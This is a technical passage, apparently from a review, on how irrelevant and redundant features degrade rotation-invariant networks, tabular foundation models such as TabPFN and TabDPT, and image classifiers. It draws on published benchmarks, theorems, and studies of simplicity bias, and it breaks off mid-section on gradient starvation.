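Ng lists multilayer networks trained by backpropagation among the rotation-invariant learners. Warmuth, Kotłowski and colleagues explain why in *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* (2024). The first layer of an MLP uses a row x only through weighted sums w·x. If the rows and the weights rotate together, those sums stay the same, and so do the outputs of the later layers. The gradient for a first-layer unit is the row x times a single number, so it rotates too. After each training step, the weights are therefore still rotated copies of what they would have been, and the predictions match. The argument holds for any number or type of later layers.

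This rotational symmetry depends on two conditions. The starting weights must come from a distribution that is the same in every direction, such as independent normal values with equal variance. Many libraries instead draw them uniformly from an interval, which breaks the symmetry. The optimiser must also treat all directions alike, as plain gradient descent does. *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (2020) lists Adam and AdaGrad as exceptions, along with L1 penalties. Adam, a very common optimiser, scales the step for each weight by the recent size of that weight's gradients, so its behaviour depends on the coordinates used to represent the data.

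Most networks used in practice therefore fall outside the strict theorem, but they may still handle irrelevant features poorly. Warmuth and colleagues worked out the paths that different optimisers take on a simple regression problem with one informative feature and noisy targets. Adam and AdaGrad curved away from the solution that uses only the informative feature, and learned the noise before the signal. This is probably because Adam's scaling lets a weight with small gradients move nearly as fast as one with large gradients, which favours the irrelevant features.

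Warmuth and colleagues got the opposite effect by replacing each weight w with a product of two trainable numbers, u·v. The gradient for u is proportional to v, and the gradient for v is proportional to u, so a weight that has already grown keeps growing quickly, while a tiny one barely moves. Plain gradient descent then gets very close to the one-feature solution before it starts fitting the noise, and training can stop at that point. In preliminary experiments with a three-layer network, making this change to the input layer also made the network much less sensitive to added noise features.

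### Does more data than features solve the problem?

The older lower bounds are uninformative once there are more rows than features. Without noise, irrelevant features may no longer reduce accuracy at that point. Ordinary linear regression, which is rotation invariant, recovers a single informative feature exactly from d independent rows, where d is the number of features.

With noise, the gap stays open. Warmuth and colleagues proved this for a regression task in which the target is the first feature plus noise of variance σ², and each of d mutually perpendicular input rows appears m times. The expected squared error of any rotation-invariant learner, beyond the unavoidable noise, is at least

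((d − 1)/d) · σ² / (σ² + m)

On this scale, always predicting zero gives an error of 1. With many features and σ² = 1, the minimum error is about 0.5 when there are as many rows as features, and 0.09 when there are ten times as many rows as features.

Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2026) extended the result to classification in *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms*. They assume that the features are independent and normally distributed, and that only s of them affect the label, through a logistic model. If the training data gave the exact probability of each label, a rotation-invariant learner could recover the true rule from slightly more than d rows. But real tables usually record only the outcome. A patient with a 70 percent risk of heart disease appears as either sick or healthy, and this randomness alone is enough for the gap to persist.

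Ghosh and colleagues measured excess risk, the average logistic loss above the lowest achievable value. For any rotation-invariant learner, it is at least on the order of (d − 1)/n, where d is the number of features and n is the number of rows. For a linear model with the product weights u·v, it is at most on the order of s·log d / n, where s is the number of features that matter. If three of 1,000 features matter, these bounds are 999/n and about 21/n, ignoring constant factors.

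Their proof of the lower bound starts by rotating the problem at random. A rotation-invariant learner does equally well on every rotated version, so its loss on the original problem equals its average loss over all of them. That average can't be lower than the loss of the best possible strategy for a problem whose rotation is unknown, and even that strategy has to use data to find the direction of the signal in d dimensions. The lower bound covers deep networks as well as linear ones, provided they meet the two conditions above. Ghosh and colleagues proved the upper bound only for the linear model.

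### Rotating real tables

These theorems describe idealised data. In *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022) looked for the same effect in real tables. They collected 45 datasets, limited training sets to 10,000 rows, and tuned each model by trying about 400 random settings per dataset. Methods that combine many decision trees beat the neural networks of the time. To find out why, Grinsztajn and colleagues altered the classification datasets that had only numerical features.

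To check how many features were dispensable, Grinsztajn and colleagues first ranked them by importance with a random forest, which is a collection of randomised decision trees, and removed the bottom half. A tree-based model lost little accuracy without those features, and a model trained only on them did poorly. The second model should have done well if the removed features had duplicated the better ones. They therefore concluded that most of the removed features were uninformative, although in a real table this remains an inference.

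Removing the low-ranked features narrowed the gap between an MLP-like network, called a Resnet, and the other models, while adding columns of standard normal noise widened it. A transformer, which first converts each feature into its own vector, was less affected than the Resnet. Grinsztajn and colleagues point out that this conversion breaks rotation invariance, and suspect that this is a key reason it helps.

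Randomly rotating every dataset barely changed the Resnet's accuracy, but it lowered the other models' accuracy so much that the ranking reversed. The Resnet now came first, followed by the transformer and then the tree-based models. A decision tree splits on one column at a time, so it does well when single columns carry meaning, as age and weight do. A rotation turns every column into a mixture of all the old ones, including any irrelevant features. Removing the less important half of the features before the rotation made the drop smaller, which links the drop to irrelevant features.

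Irrelevant features explain only part of the accuracy gap between neural networks and tree-based models. Grinsztajn and colleagues also smoothed the labels in the training data. This clearly hurt the tree-based models but had little effect on the networks, which suggests that the networks had not been learning the sharp, irregular patterns that smoothing removes. Their ranking of tree-based models above networks is now out of date, since it predates the strong pretrained models discussed in the next section.

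### A case from particle physics

In *Back to the Roots*, Finke, Hein and colleagues (2023) found a much steeper loss in simulated Large Hadron Collider data. They trained classifiers to tell a sample of background events from a sample containing 772 signal events and about 120,000 background events. The score was the share of signal events a classifier kept, divided by the square root of the share of background events it kept. For example, keeping 30 percent of the signal and 0.04 percent of the background gives a score of 15, while random selection never scores above 1.

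With four physical features, the tree-based classifier reached a maximum score of 15, and the neural network did somewhat worse. Adding five columns of normally distributed noise cut the network's maximum to below 4, even though Finke and colleagues averaged the predictions of 50 trained networks. The tree-based classifier still did clearly better than random selection with 50 noise columns. Although the dataset looks large, the two samples differed only in 772 events, and half of the data went to validation. A table's row count can therefore be a misleading guide to how many irrelevant features a network will tolerate.

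Uninformative real measurements caused the same problem as artificial noise. For a second kind of signal, two of the four standard features were nearly useless, and the network did essentially no better than chance. The trees still got a modest improvement from the other two features.

Finke and colleagues also repeated the rotation test. Rotating the four features halved the trees' maximum score, and with three noise columns added, the rotated trees did no better than random selection. The network's score dropped by about 2 and stayed above the random level. A small drop is expected because the network was trained with Adam and so was not exactly rotation invariant. Other tree-based methods were less robust than the one Finke and colleagues chose. With ten noise columns, a random forest and two versions of AdaBoost, an older way of combining trees, lost much of their performance.

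### How many rows are enough?

In *Quantifying the impact of uninformative features on the performance of supervised classification*, Lei, Zanchettin and colleagues (2023) tested 15 scikit-learn algorithms, including an MLP, on synthetic datasets, varying the number of irrelevant features up to 8,000. The datasets had two to nine classes. Each class was a round cluster of 1,000 points in two informative dimensions, with neighbouring centres 3.2 standard deviations apart.

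More classes make the task harder, so Lei and colleagues rescaled accuracy into a relative loss. A loss of 0 means the best possible accuracy (94 percent for two clusters and 85 percent for nine), and 100 means random guessing. With two clusters, a classifier with 72 percent accuracy has a loss of 50.

Some algorithms lost more than 25 points with 100 irrelevant features, while others hardly changed with 8,000. For most, the loss depended on the ratio of irrelevant features to rows per cluster. The formula for the linear classifier likewise contains d and n only as a ratio. Lei and colleagues conclude that there should be more rows per cluster than irrelevant features to keep the loss below 10 percent. The most robust algorithms needed only about a hundredth as many rows. Nearest-neighbour classification did not follow this ratio pattern, and extra rows helped it less.

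With more than 1,000 irrelevant features, neither the MLP nor the random forest improved much when the clusters were moved further apart to make the classes easier to distinguish. The forest probably improved little because it considers only a random subset of the columns at each split. With 8,002 columns, the usual subset has about 89, and nearly 98 percent of such subsets contain neither informative feature.

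The rule of one row per irrelevant feature is only a rough guide. Lei and colleagues drew irrelevant features uniformly between 0 and 1, so their standard deviation is 0.29, compared with 1 for the informative features within each cluster. For the averaging classifier described earlier, noise columns this narrow add 1/144 as much variance to the score as standard normal ones. Rescaling all columns to the same spread, a common step before training a network, would remove that advantage. Lei and colleagues also mostly used fixed settings and left out larger deep learning models.

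They checked their findings on 713 blood cells of three types, which are easy to tell apart by the levels of two surface proteins. They added the activity levels of up to 8,405 genes that carry little information as irrelevant features. Nearest-neighbour classification and the support vector machine again lost a good deal of accuracy. With some algorithms, the genes reduced accuracy less than the same number of uniform random columns did, probably because some genes still carried a little information about the cell type.

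### Curved patterns among decoys

The informative features in all the synthetic tests so far have a simple average relationship with the label, but those in the ring and XOR datasets from the previous section do not. In *A quantitative benchmark of neural network feature selection methods*, the version of their study published in December 2024, Passemiers, Folco and colleagues report how networks performed on these 1,000-row datasets as the number of irrelevant features, which they call decoys, increased.

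On the ring, every network was close to random guessing once the table had more than 32 features. A random forest did better and ranked the two informative features first even among 2,048, although its predictions also got worse as the number of features grew. The averaging classifier helps explain the networks' difficulty, because both classes have the same average value on each ring feature. In the first steps of training, those features therefore look no different from decoys.

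On XOR, the networks had a limited advantage. LassoNet did best. It uses an L1-type penalty to drop whole input features and sets the penalty's strength on held-out data. Its ROC-AUC stayed above 0.9 with up to 512 features, while most other methods' scores fell sharply from 128 features on. The random forest did worse here than on the ring, because splitting on one XOR feature does not separate the classes until the tree also splits on the other. So the advantage of trees depends on the pattern as well as the number of irrelevant features.

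Passemiers and colleagues also trained a small network, with two hidden layers of 16 units, on decoy features alone, which carried no information about the labels. With 64 of these random features, the network could still fit all 1,000 training labels. It had 1,329 parameters, more than the number of training rows, and 1,024 of them were weights on the inputs. LassoNet did not fit the random labels even with 2,048 features.

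In the main tests, training stopped once performance on held-out rows no longer improved. This limits memorising, but it can't help the network find a signal it has missed. Passemiers and colleagues also automatically searched for better settings, including the number of layers, the learning rate and the regularisation, for up to 12 hours per dataset, but the tuned networks still reached a ROC-AUC of only about 0.57 on the ring and 0.58 on XOR, where 0.5 is random guessing.

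They then tested whether attribution methods, which score how much each feature contributes to a network's output, could identify the informative pair. The table below gives the share of informative features among each method's top two, averaged over datasets with 2 to 2,048 features. Saliency maps and integrated gradients compute their scores from the network's gradients. Mutual information uses no network and measures how much each feature alone reveals about the label.

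| Method | Ring | XOR |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps | 31.8% | 57.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 30.3% | 56.8% |
| LassoNet | 34.8% | 81.8% |
| Random forest | 100% | 54.5% |
| Mutual information | 92.6% | 18.2% |

These averages overstate how well the methods perform. Every method gets a perfect score on a table with only two features, and random ranking scores 50 percent on one with four. Over all the widths, random ranking would average 18.2 percent, which is exactly what mutual information scored on XOR. The gradient-based methods beat that by only 12 to 14 points on the ring. The attribution methods may not be at fault, since even a perfect one could not identify the ring features if the network had never learned to use them.

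The same study includes Madelon, where the classes also overlap on each feature taken alone. Passemiers and colleagues had each method choose 20 of Madelon's 500 features, trained a random forest on them, and combined two measures of the forest's performance into one score. The score was 0.965 with features chosen by a random forest and 0.950 with LassoNet's, but only 0.613 with those chosen using saliency maps. On GISETTE, where the task is to tell 4s from 9s, every method scored 0.994 or 0.995. Each method kept 3,500 of the 5,000 features, so its selection could include many poor ones without noticeably lowering the score.

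## Do pretrained tabular models ignore irrelevant and redundant features?

The networks in the previous section were trained from scratch on each table, so their weights also fit chance correlations in its rows. A tabular foundation model's weights stay fixed when it is applied to a new table. Its robustness to useless columns depends on its design and the tables used to pretrain it.

The first TabPFN lost accuracy when its developers added irrelevant features. Several later models lose almost none, even with seven irrelevant features for every original one. Adding redundant features has reduced TabPFN's accuracy only a little in tests, but it changes which columns the predictions depend on.

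### Pretraining on synthetic tables

Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *TabPFN*, trained a network on about nine million small synthetic tables. For a typical table, the process works like this:

1. A program draws a random causal graph. The value at each node is a random function of the nodes that point to it, plus noise.
2. The program picks some nodes as features and another as the target. It runs the graph once per row and cuts the target's range into classes.
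3. It hides the labels of some rows. The network receives the whole table and outputs class probabilities for the hidden labels.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to make the correct labels more probable.

To use the trained network, a user gives it the labelled rows of a real table, called the context, and the rows to classify, called the query. The network classifies the query rows in a single pass.

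The best possible answer in step 3 is an average over every mechanism that could have produced the table:

p(y | x, D) ∝ ∫ p(y | x, φ) · p(D | φ) · p(φ) dφ

Here D is the set of labelled rows and φ is one mechanism, such as a particular graph. The prior, p(φ), is how often the program draws that mechanism, and p(D | φ) is how probable the labelled rows are under it. Pretraining pushes the network towards the Bayesian prediction under this prior. If the program rarely generates tables with irrelevant columns, the network's predictions will tend to reflect a low prior probability that a column in a real table is irrelevant.

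Pretraining also discourages reliance on chance correlations. Hu and Ghelichi point out that a random column's correlation with the label in one table does not carry over to the next. A network that relied on such correlations would make worse predictions across the pretraining tables.

### Row tokens and cell tokens

These models are transformers, which process their input as a set of tokens, each a list of numbers. In an attention layer, every token computes a weight for each token it can take information from, then adds a weighted average of their contents to its own.

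The first TabPFN multiplies each row's features by a fixed matrix to produce one token per row. This mixes the columns before the network compares any of them with the labels. The query rows then attend to the labelled rows. TabDPT, which was pretrained on real tables, also uses one token per row.

TabPFN v2 gives each cell its own token, as *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* explains. Each layer applies attention twice, first among the cells of a row and then among the cells of a column. Each column therefore keeps its own tokens throughout the network, so the network can gather evidence about that column and adjust its influence. The default version instead puts two features in each token. It also adds a random vector to each feature's tokens to help the network tell apart columns with identical statistics.

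Cell tokens require more computation, which grows with the square of the number of features as well as the square of the number of rows. The design is meant to make column order irrelevant, but Liu and colleagues found that reordering the columns still shifted TabPFN's predictions.

### The first TabPFN

Hollmann and colleagues tested the first TabPFN on real two-class datasets with up to 50 features, adding shuffled copies of existing columns. TabPFN and an MLP both performed worse as the number of shuffled columns grew, while the performance of LightGBM, a tree-based method, stayed roughly constant. They attributed TabPFN's decline to a prior that did not allow for many uninformative features, and proposed adding more such features to the pretraining tables.

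Hollmann and colleagues also rotated the features. LightGBM's accuracy fell the most, the MLP's did not change, and TabPFN's fell only slightly. They therefore linked TabPFN's trouble with irrelevant features to Ng's theorem on rotation-invariant learners, although the theorem does not strictly apply because TabPFN is not fully rotation-invariant.

A very wide table can still be easy to classify. In *What exactly has TabPFN learned to do?*, McCarter (2025) ran the first TabPFN on a cancer dataset with 57 samples and 22,283 gene measurements. TabPFN was limited to 100 features, so the software gave the network subsets of the features and averaged 32 passes. It almost matched logistic regression and clearly beat a support vector machine and XGBoost, a tree-based method. Many genes probably carry some information about cancer, so a small subset can be enough. Using subsets would work badly on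 a wide table with only two informative columns.

McCarter also tested exact copies of a feature. The training data were two rows, one from each class, with a single feature equal to +1 in one row and −1 in the other. Repeating that feature 4, 16 or 64 times pushed TabPFN's probabilities further from 0.5, though each increase had less effect than the last. The copies contained no new information, so the network became more confident without reason. The mistake is partly understandable, because two rows are too few to distinguish 64 copies from 64 separate measurements that agree. Measuring accuracy would not reveal the problem if every prediction stayed on the same side of 0.5.

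### Two informative features among 512

TabPFN v2 introduced cell tokens and a new prior. Some of the prior's causal graphs have several disconnected pieces, and features from a piece that does not contain the target are irrelevant. The pretraining tables therefore include the irrelevant features that Hollmann and colleagues had wanted to add.

Hu and Ghelichi tested TabPFN on synthetic two-class problems with two informative features. They increased the number of features from 4 to 512 by adding irrelevant ones, and ROC-AUC stayed high throughout. They also measured how much attention each feature received. In a table with six irrelevant features, attention went mainly to the label in an early layer, spread across the features in the middle layers, and concentrated on the two informative features in the last layer. Those two also ranked first and second by attention in the wider tables.

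In the next test, Hu and Ghelichi kept the total at 512 features but replaced up to 128 of the irrelevant ones with nonlinear transformations of the two informative features. ROC-AUC again stayed high, but the informative features received a smaller share of attention, and sometimes one of them dropped out of the top two.

SHAP values also changed. SHAP divides a prediction among the features according to how much each one changes the output, averaged over different combinations of the other features. With eight transformed features in the table, one informative feature still had the highest SHAP importance, but the other was no longer in the top two.

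The predictions may still be sound. Hu and Ghelichi suggest that the model can get the same signal from the transformed features. But anyone who used the importance scores to identify the features that generated the label would have picked a wrong one, and could not have detected the mistake from the steady ROC-AUC.

The SHAP result is better evidence than the attention weights of a change in what the model relies on, because SHAP values describe changes in the output. A token with a large attention weight may contain little relevant information, and later layers can cancel its effect.

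### Seven irrelevant features for each original one

Hu and Ghelichi tested only TabPFN. In *Architecture Alignment with Sparse Priors in Tabular Foundation Models*, Zhao, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) compared several released models in a paired design. They used only regression tasks, so they mainly measured R², the share of the target's variance that the predictions explain, rather than classification accuracy.

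The synthetic tasks used Friedman's function, which has five informative features. Zhao and colleagues added up to 35 irrelevant features with the same uniform distribution. They generated 50 tasks for each of seven combinations of table size and noise level.

They also used 42 real datasets from OpenML, a public repository, with at most 1,000 rows each. They appended up to seven copies of each table to itself, shuffling the rows of each copy separately, and then shuffled the columns.

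The table shows the median drop in R² with seven irrelevant features per original one. A negative number means a slight improvement.

| Model | Friedman tasks | OpenML datasets |
|---|---|---|
| TabDPT v1.2 | 0.0370 | 0.0713 |
| TabPFN v2 | 0.0008 | 0.0014 |
| TabPFN v2.5 | −0.0002 | 0.0011 |
| TabPFN v3 | 0.0014 | 0.0017 |
| TabICL v2 | 0.0021 | 0.0026 |

All five models performed similarly on the original tables. When irrelevant features were added, TabDPT lost more performance than TabPFN v2 on 98.9 percent of the Friedman tasks and on 40 of the 42 real datasets. The difference became clear only in tables with many irrelevant features. With one irrelevant feature per original feature, TabDPT's median extra loss was 0.0006 on the Friedman tasks and 0.0022 on the real datasets.

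TabPFN v2 is built for at most 500 features, and above that limit its software gives the network only a subset. This may have helped it on the real tables that grew beyond 500 features, but the Friedman tables never had more than 40, so discarded columns can't explain the result there.

### The null-feature shift

A drop in R² does not show whether a model's predictions respond to the irrelevant values themselves. Zhao and colleagues, who call irrelevant features "null", measured this separately. They shuffled one irrelevant feature among the query rows, left everything else unchanged, and compared the new predictions with the old ones:

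null-feature shift = RMSE(new predictions, old predictions) / SD(query targets)

RMSE is the root mean squared difference and SD is the standard deviation. If the targets are house prices with a standard deviation of $100,000, a shift of 0.02 means that shuffling the irrelevant column typically changes a prediction by about $2,000. An ideal model would have a shift close to zero.

At the highest ratio of irrelevant features, TabDPT's median shift was 0.0188 on the Friedman tasks and 0.0180 on the real datasets, compared with 0.0029 and 0.0021 for TabPFN v2. As a positive control, Zhao and colleagues also shuffled the informative Friedman features and the original columns of the real tables. Both models responded about ten times as strongly to this shuffling, so TabPFN v2's small shift was not because it is generally unresponsive.

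The shifts can also help explain TabDPT's loss of accuracy. If each irrelevant feature only added its own small error to the prediction, the variance it added would be half the square of its shift. Thirty-five features with a shift of 0.0188 would then lower R² by about 0.006, much less than the observed 0.037. Most of the loss therefore probably came from poorer use of the informative features. Consistent with this, Zhao and colleagues found that TabDPT's response to those features weakened as the table gained irrelevant ones, while TabPFN v2's remained stable.

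Newer versions of TabDPT handle irrelevant features better. Between versions 1.0 and 1.3, the median drop in R² shrank from 0.1466 to 0.0089 on the Friedman tasks, and from 0.1205 to 0.0619 on the real datasets. The releases differ in training data, preprocessing and other settings, so it is unclear which change helped.

### What the best predictor does with irrelevant features

TabDPT and TabPFN v2 differ in more than their tokens, so Zhao and colleagues trained small models of both designs on the same linear regression problems, for which they could calculate the best possible predictions exactly.

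Each task has d features, k of which are active, meaning they affect the target. The program picks the active features at random and draws their coefficients from a normal distribution with variance 1/k, which keeps the average signal strength the same for every k. A task is dense if all features are active and sparse otherwise. The columns of the context are orthogonal, so none duplicates another.

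For each feature j, let c_j be the average of the feature times the target over the n labelled rows. The averaging classifier in the previous section used the same quantity as its weight. The Bayes predictor, which has the lowest possible expected squared error, instead gives feature j the coefficient

λ · q_j · c_j

The factor λ shrinks all the coefficients equally to allow for noise. The factor q_j is the probability, given the labelled rows, that feature j is active. It works as a gate that lets through features with strong evidence and nearly shuts out the rest. If exactly one feature is active, the gate is

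q_j = exp(θ·c_j²) / Σ exp(θ·c_r²)

where the sum runs over all features r, and θ grows with the number of rows and shrinks with the noise.

With ten features, 100 rows and noise with a standard deviation of 1.5, θ ≈ 21.7. If one feature has c = 0.6 and the other nine have c = 0.15, a typical value for pure noise here, the gate is 0.994 for the first feature and less than 0.001 for each of the others. The final coefficients are then 0.58 for the first feature and almost zero for the rest. If the first feature had c = 0.3, its gate would be only 0.33 because the evidence would be much weaker.

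In a dense task every gate equals 1, and the predictor multiplies each c_j by the same λ, which would be 0.82 with the numbers above. In the sparse task, this rule would give each of the nine irrelevant features a coefficient of 0.12.

### A limit on simple row comparisons

The dense rule predicts a weighted sum of the labelled rows' targets, weighting each target by how similar its row is to the query across all features. A sparse task also needs the gate, which uses those targets to determine which features should count in the comparison.

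Zhao and colleagues proved a theorem about predictors that are affine in the targets of the labelled rows, meaning that they output a constant plus a weighted sum of those targets. The constant and weights can depend on the features in any way, but not on the targets. For every k, the best such predictor is the dense rule. It matches the Bayes predictor if all features are active, and has a strictly larger expected error if any are inactive.

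The proof depends on setting the variance of the coefficients to 1/k. This makes the means, variances and covariances of the targets the same for every k. The expected squared error of an affine predictor depends only on these quantities, so the same affine predictor is best for every k. In a sparse task, the gate varies with the data, so a rule that shrinks every coefficient equally can't reproduce it.

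A single row-attention layer without softmax, the usual step that turns scores into weights that sum to 1, can compute this kind of affine predictor. The theorem does not cover real row-token models, which have many nonlinear layers. It gives a reason to expect them to have difficulty with sparse tasks, but does not prove that they must fail.

A cell-token model can compute the gate more directly. Attention along a row can copy the target to every feature's cell, and attention down a column can then average the products of feature and target to get c_j. If only one feature is active, a final attention step across the features can use the q_j as weights. Zhao and colleagues showed that an idealised network could approximate this as closely as desired, and extended the construction to any number of active features.

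### Two designs trained on the same tasks

Zhao and colleagues used 10 or 20 features, with one, half or all of them active. They trained separate models for each combination, with three random seeds per design. They chose learning rates for both designs from the same range and set the same limit on training steps. The row-token models had about 394,000 parameters and the cell-token models about 356,000.

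Every model was tested on 32,000 new tasks. Its error is how far its predictions were from the Bayes predictor's, scaled so that 0 is a perfect match and a model that always predicts zero scores 1. With one active feature, the row-token models' error was about 0.34 higher for tables with 10 features and 0.63 higher for tables with 20. When all features were active, the difference almost disappeared.

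Nearly all of the difference in error between the row-token and cell-token models on sparse tasks came from the coefficients they effectively gave to the features. With one active feature among 20, this part of the error was 0.685 for the row-token models and 0.060 for the cell-token models. On dense tasks, the row-token models' coefficients were slightly more accurate.

This is good evidence that the design itself affects how well a model learns to suppress irrelevant features, because both designs learned from the same tasks. It is weaker evidence about what row-token models could eventually learn, because with one active feature, their best results came at or near the end of the allowed training, and more training might have narrowed the gap. The designs also differed in depth and amount of computation.

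Zhao and colleagues then looked for the gate inside the trained cell-token models and TabPFN v2. They weakened by 10 percent the information that one feature's tokens passed to the others, and measured the effect on the coefficients. For active features, the change mostly affected the feature's own coefficient. In the last layer, after adjusting for each feature's c_j, weakening a feature in the query rows affected its own coefficient 5.1 times as strongly for active features as for inactive ones in the small models, and 2.3 times as strongly in TabPFN v2. A feature's effect therefore passes partly through its own tokens, although the test does not show where the network determines which features matter.

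### Design or pretraining data?

The controlled experiment does not establish why TabDPT and TabPFN v2 behave so differently, because the released models also differ in pretraining data, size, preprocessing and how many predictions they average. Robustness also does not require separate cell tokens throughout the network, since TabICL v2 was robust despite compressing its columns before making predictions.

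Pretraining data can make a large difference. In *TabPFN-Wide*, Kolberg, Kreuer and colleagues (2025) tested TabPFN v2 on five cancer classification datasets with 14,000 to 19,000 features, far above the model's limit. Its average ROC-AUC was 0.81, compared with 0.96 for a random forest. They then continued its pretraining on synthetic tables with up to 5,000 features, without changing the architecture, and the average rose to 0.97. Many of the extra columns in those tables were noisy mixtures of other columns, so the network was trained on redundant features in particular.

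TabPFN-Wide also handled irrelevant features well. In simulated genetic data, Kolberg and colleagues kept the number of DNA variants that influenced the label fixed and added more and more variants that did not. TabPFN-Wide and XGBoost lost the least performance, while the first version of TabICL soon did little better than random guessing. Kolberg and colleagues tried the same kind of extra pretraining on TabICL without success, and could not tell whether its architecture or the choice of training tables caused the failure.

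If recent models already discount useless columns, removing those columns by hand should bring little benefit. Wu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tabular Foundation Models Still Need Feature Engineering?*, tried 26 ways of preparing the features on 13 real datasets with at most 41 features each. Four were feature selection or reduction methods, including a filter for strongly correlated columns. The typical method improved none of the models. On the classification datasets, even the best method for each dataset, chosen using the test results, raised TabPFN v3's macro-F1 (a score that gives every class equal weight) by a median of only 0.25 percentage points, compared with 1.21 for the first TabPFN. These figures pool all 26 methods, so they do not show how much of the gain came from removing redundant columns.

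## Which of several redundant features does a network use?

When two features carry the same information, the training data don't determine which one a classifier should use. Its choice depends on the learning algorithm, the scale of each column and how easily the network can extract each feature. Either choice gives the same accuracy as long as new rows resemble the training rows, but the choice matters if one of the features later changes.

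### Identical copies in a linear model

If a linear classifier has the score w1·x1 + w2·x2, and x2 is an exact copy of x1, the score equals (w1 + w2)·x1, so the data determine only the sum of the weights. If the best sum is 2, the weights (1, 1), (2, 0) and (5, −3) all give the same predictions.

Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the average, over the rows, of an error term times the feature's value. This average is the same for two identical columns, so their weights move by the same amount at every step. Suppose the weights must sum to 2 to fit the data. If both start at zero, both end at 1. If they start at 0.3 and −0.1, they stay 0.4 apart and end at 1.2 and 0.8.

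An L2 penalty leads to an even split from any starting point. The penalty is 1² + 1² = 2 for the weights (1, 1), but 2² + 0² = 4 for (2, 0). With m copies, each gets 1/m of the total weight. An L1 penalty is 2 in both cases, and for any other split of the same total without negative weights, so it doesn't determine the split. The result then depends on the details of the software. Coordinate descent, a common method for L1 problems, optimises one weight at a time. Starting from zero, it would give all the weight to whichever copy comes first in the table and leave the other at zero.

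### Scale and number of copies

Now suppose that x2 is three times x1. The gradient for w2 is then three times as large at every step, so starting from zero, w2 = 3·w1 throughout training. The contribution of x2 to the score is

w2·x2 = (3·w1)·(3·x1) = 9·w1·x1

which is nine times the contribution of x1. If the best total coefficient on x1 is again 2, the weights are 0.2 and 0.6, and the two columns contribute 0.2·x1 and 1.8·x1. An L2 penalty gives the same split. In the hospital table, weight in pounds would contribute almost five times as much as the same weight in kilograms, because 2.2² ≈ 4.9. With unequal scales, even the L1 penalty has a single solution, which puts everything on the larger column because a smaller weight is enough there.

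Adam splits the weight differently from gradient descent. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) recounts that, for logistic regression on linearly separable data, gradient descent tends towards the solution with the smallest L2 norm, while Adam tends towards the one whose largest weight is as small as possible. For the scaled copy, Adam gives weights of 0.5 and 0.5, so the larger column contributes three times as much as the smaller one, compared with nine times under gradient descent.

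Rescaling all columns to the same spread removes this effect, but not the effect of repetition. Under gradient descent, nine identical copies of a column have the same effect as one copy scaled by 3, because each copy adds its own share to the score. A network therefore initially learns faster from a fact that the table records nine times than from a fact recorded once.

When one feature is a noisy copy of another, further training can correct how the first step divides weight between them. In the three-column table, the first step from zero gives x1 and its noisy copy x2 equal weight, because the added noise averages out across rows. A classifier with equal weights is right about 92 percent of the time. Its mistakes are on rows where the noise in x2 outweighs the signal, and later steps reduce them by shifting weight towards x1. The data can't correct the split between exact copies, because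 their values are the same in every row.

### Colour, shape and texture

Nonlinear networks rarely rely equally on features that differ in difficulty. Experiments on this often use "feature" to mean a property that spans many inputs, such as an object's colour.

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) generated images of a single object with one of ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. Each experiment used 4,900 training images in seven classes. In one version, shape and colour matched perfectly, so either alone gave the label. Every triangle might be red, for example, and every trapezoid orange. Texture varied independently. Another version paired shape with texture and made colour irrelevant.

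They trained two standard image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, and then froze the weights. To find out what a network had encoded, they trained a decoder, a single linear layer, to predict the colour, shape or texture from the activity in one of the network's upper layers. They did the same with untrained networks for comparison.

Both architectures favoured colour over shape, and shape over texture. After AlexNet was trained on the colour-shape pair, a decoder could read colour from it almost perfectly. Shape was much harder to decode, and in some layers harder than before training, even though it predicted the label perfectly. Colour was already the easiest to decode and texture the hardest in untrained networks, so the random starting weights gave some properties an advantage before training.

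Hermann and Lampinen used a second dataset to test whether a network would rely on an easy feature even when it was less reliable than a difficult one. In each 32-bit row, 16 bits contained an easy feature that a linear rule could extract, and the other 16 contained a difficult feature that required an exclusive-or. The difficult feature matched the label in 90 percent of rows, while the easy feature's match rate was varied from 50 to 100 percent. They trained a five-layer MLP on 256 rows and measured its reliance on each feature with test rows in which the other feature was unrelated to the label. The MLP relied more on the easy feature than on the difficult one even when the easy feature matched the label in only 80 percent of training rows.

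This measure of reliance is stronger evidence than the decoders, because a network can encode one feature more strongly than another without relying on it more. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained an MLP to report two independent features through separate outputs. The easy feature was the value of a single bit, and the hard one was the parity of four others. The MLP reported both perfectly on new rows, yet the easy feature accounted for far more of the variation in its last hidden layer. The image results therefore show which property was easier to decode from the networks, but don't measure how much each property affected the predictions.

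### Simplicity bias

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested the predictions directly and found a more extreme preference. They defined a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces its decision boundary needs. In one of their datasets, any coordinate alone determines the label. The first coordinate is positive for one class and negative for the other, so a single threshold is enough. Each of the other coordinates has five slabs, separate intervals that alternate between the classes, and so needs four thresholds.

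Shah and colleagues measured how much the networks relied on a set of coordinates by replacing its values with those from other random rows, which kept the relationships within the set but broke its link to the label. Accuracy fell to chance when they randomised the simple coordinate, but barely changed when they randomised all the slab coordinates together, even when there were 249 of them. Networks trained on the same number of rows without the simple coordinate reached 100 percent accuracy, so the slabs were not too hard to learn.

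The preference could also reduce accuracy. In another dataset, the simple coordinate predicted the label correctly for only 95 percent of rows, while each of the others, now with seven slabs, still predicted it correctly for every row. Networks trained on all the coordinates scored 94 to 95 percent on test data and did not use the seven-slab coordinates. They classified at least 98 percent of the training rows correctly, so they must have fitted most of the rows that the simple coordinate got wrong, but in a way that didn't generalize to new rows.

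Shah and colleagues found the same pattern in images that joined a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset to a photograph from CIFAR-10. One class paired a 0 with a car, and the other paired a 1 with a truck. Four large image networks relied only on the digit, although one of them could tell the cars from the trucks with 95.4 percent accuracy when it had to use the photographs.

### Gradient starvation

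A simple feature can block a complex one because of how the usual classification loss works. With a label y of 1 or −1 and a score s, each row's influence on the next training step is proportional to

1 / (1 + exp(y·s))

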